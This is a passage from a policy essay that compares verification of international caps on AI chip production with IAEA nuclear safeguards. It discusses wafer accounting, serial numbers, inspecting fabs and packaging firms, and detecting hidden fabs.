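Nuclear inspectors cannot measure intentions either, and the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. The IAEA therefore tracks the material that any bomb would need. A cap based on the arithmetic units in each chip package would follow the same approach, while a cap on chips "for AI" would give inspectors nothing comparable to measure.

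Chip production also leaves fewer distinctive traces than uranium enrichment. Inspectors can find particles of enriched uranium by wiping a wall long after the equipment is gone. A fab that has made accelerators leaves much the same residue as one that has made phone chips, so inspectors who arrive after production has ended would have to rely on masks, records and purchased products.

There is no agreed chip equivalent of the IAEA's bomb-sized quantities. The 10,000 H100s used above are one possible choice. Another is the 16 that the MIRI draft allows in an unmonitored group, which would fit on a quarter of a wafer. An authority would have to choose a quantity before it could decide how many wafers to sample or how often to visit.

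### Few fabs and countable items

In other ways fabs are easier to monitor than nuclear plants. About half a dozen companies make logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, probably at a few dozen sites, so an authority could afford permanent inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union once posted 30 people at each of three missile assembly plants to check everything large enough to be a banned missile. The 2010 New START treaty dropped this practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. Guarding a fab's exits would be harder than guarding a missile plant's, because 1,000 wafers fit into 40 boxes, which fit in one van. But reading the number on each wafer would take far less work than measuring tonnes of powder at a nuclear plant.

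The numbering can continue after the wafers leave the fab. A packaging firm can record which wafer each die came from and give the finished chip its own serial number. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) points out that inspectors at a data centre can confirm that the right chips are there only if they have a record of which ones should be. A wafer balance linked to serial numbers would give them an independent list.

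*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rates a similar stock list for data centres as hard to achieve at present, because no international body has the power to demand it. A wafer balance for a fab would need the same power, but it should be easier to start, since fabs already track their wafers and some foundries already report quantities to BIS.

An authority would also need its own version of the Additional Protocol. It could require declarations from mask shops, packaging firms, and makers of memory and chipmaking machines, and make short-notice visits to each. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* adds surveillance for new fabs under construction. A modern fab is a very large building that uses a lot of electricity, and clues of that kind gave Tarmiya away.

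An authority looking for hidden fabs would have to track older printing machines as well as the most advanced ones, which come from one company, ASML of the Netherlands. SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips on an older generation of machines, which many more fabs own. After Iraq, Thorne warned against assuming that a hidden programme would use the most advanced technology, because the calutrons there used a method that the United States had abandoned decades earlier.
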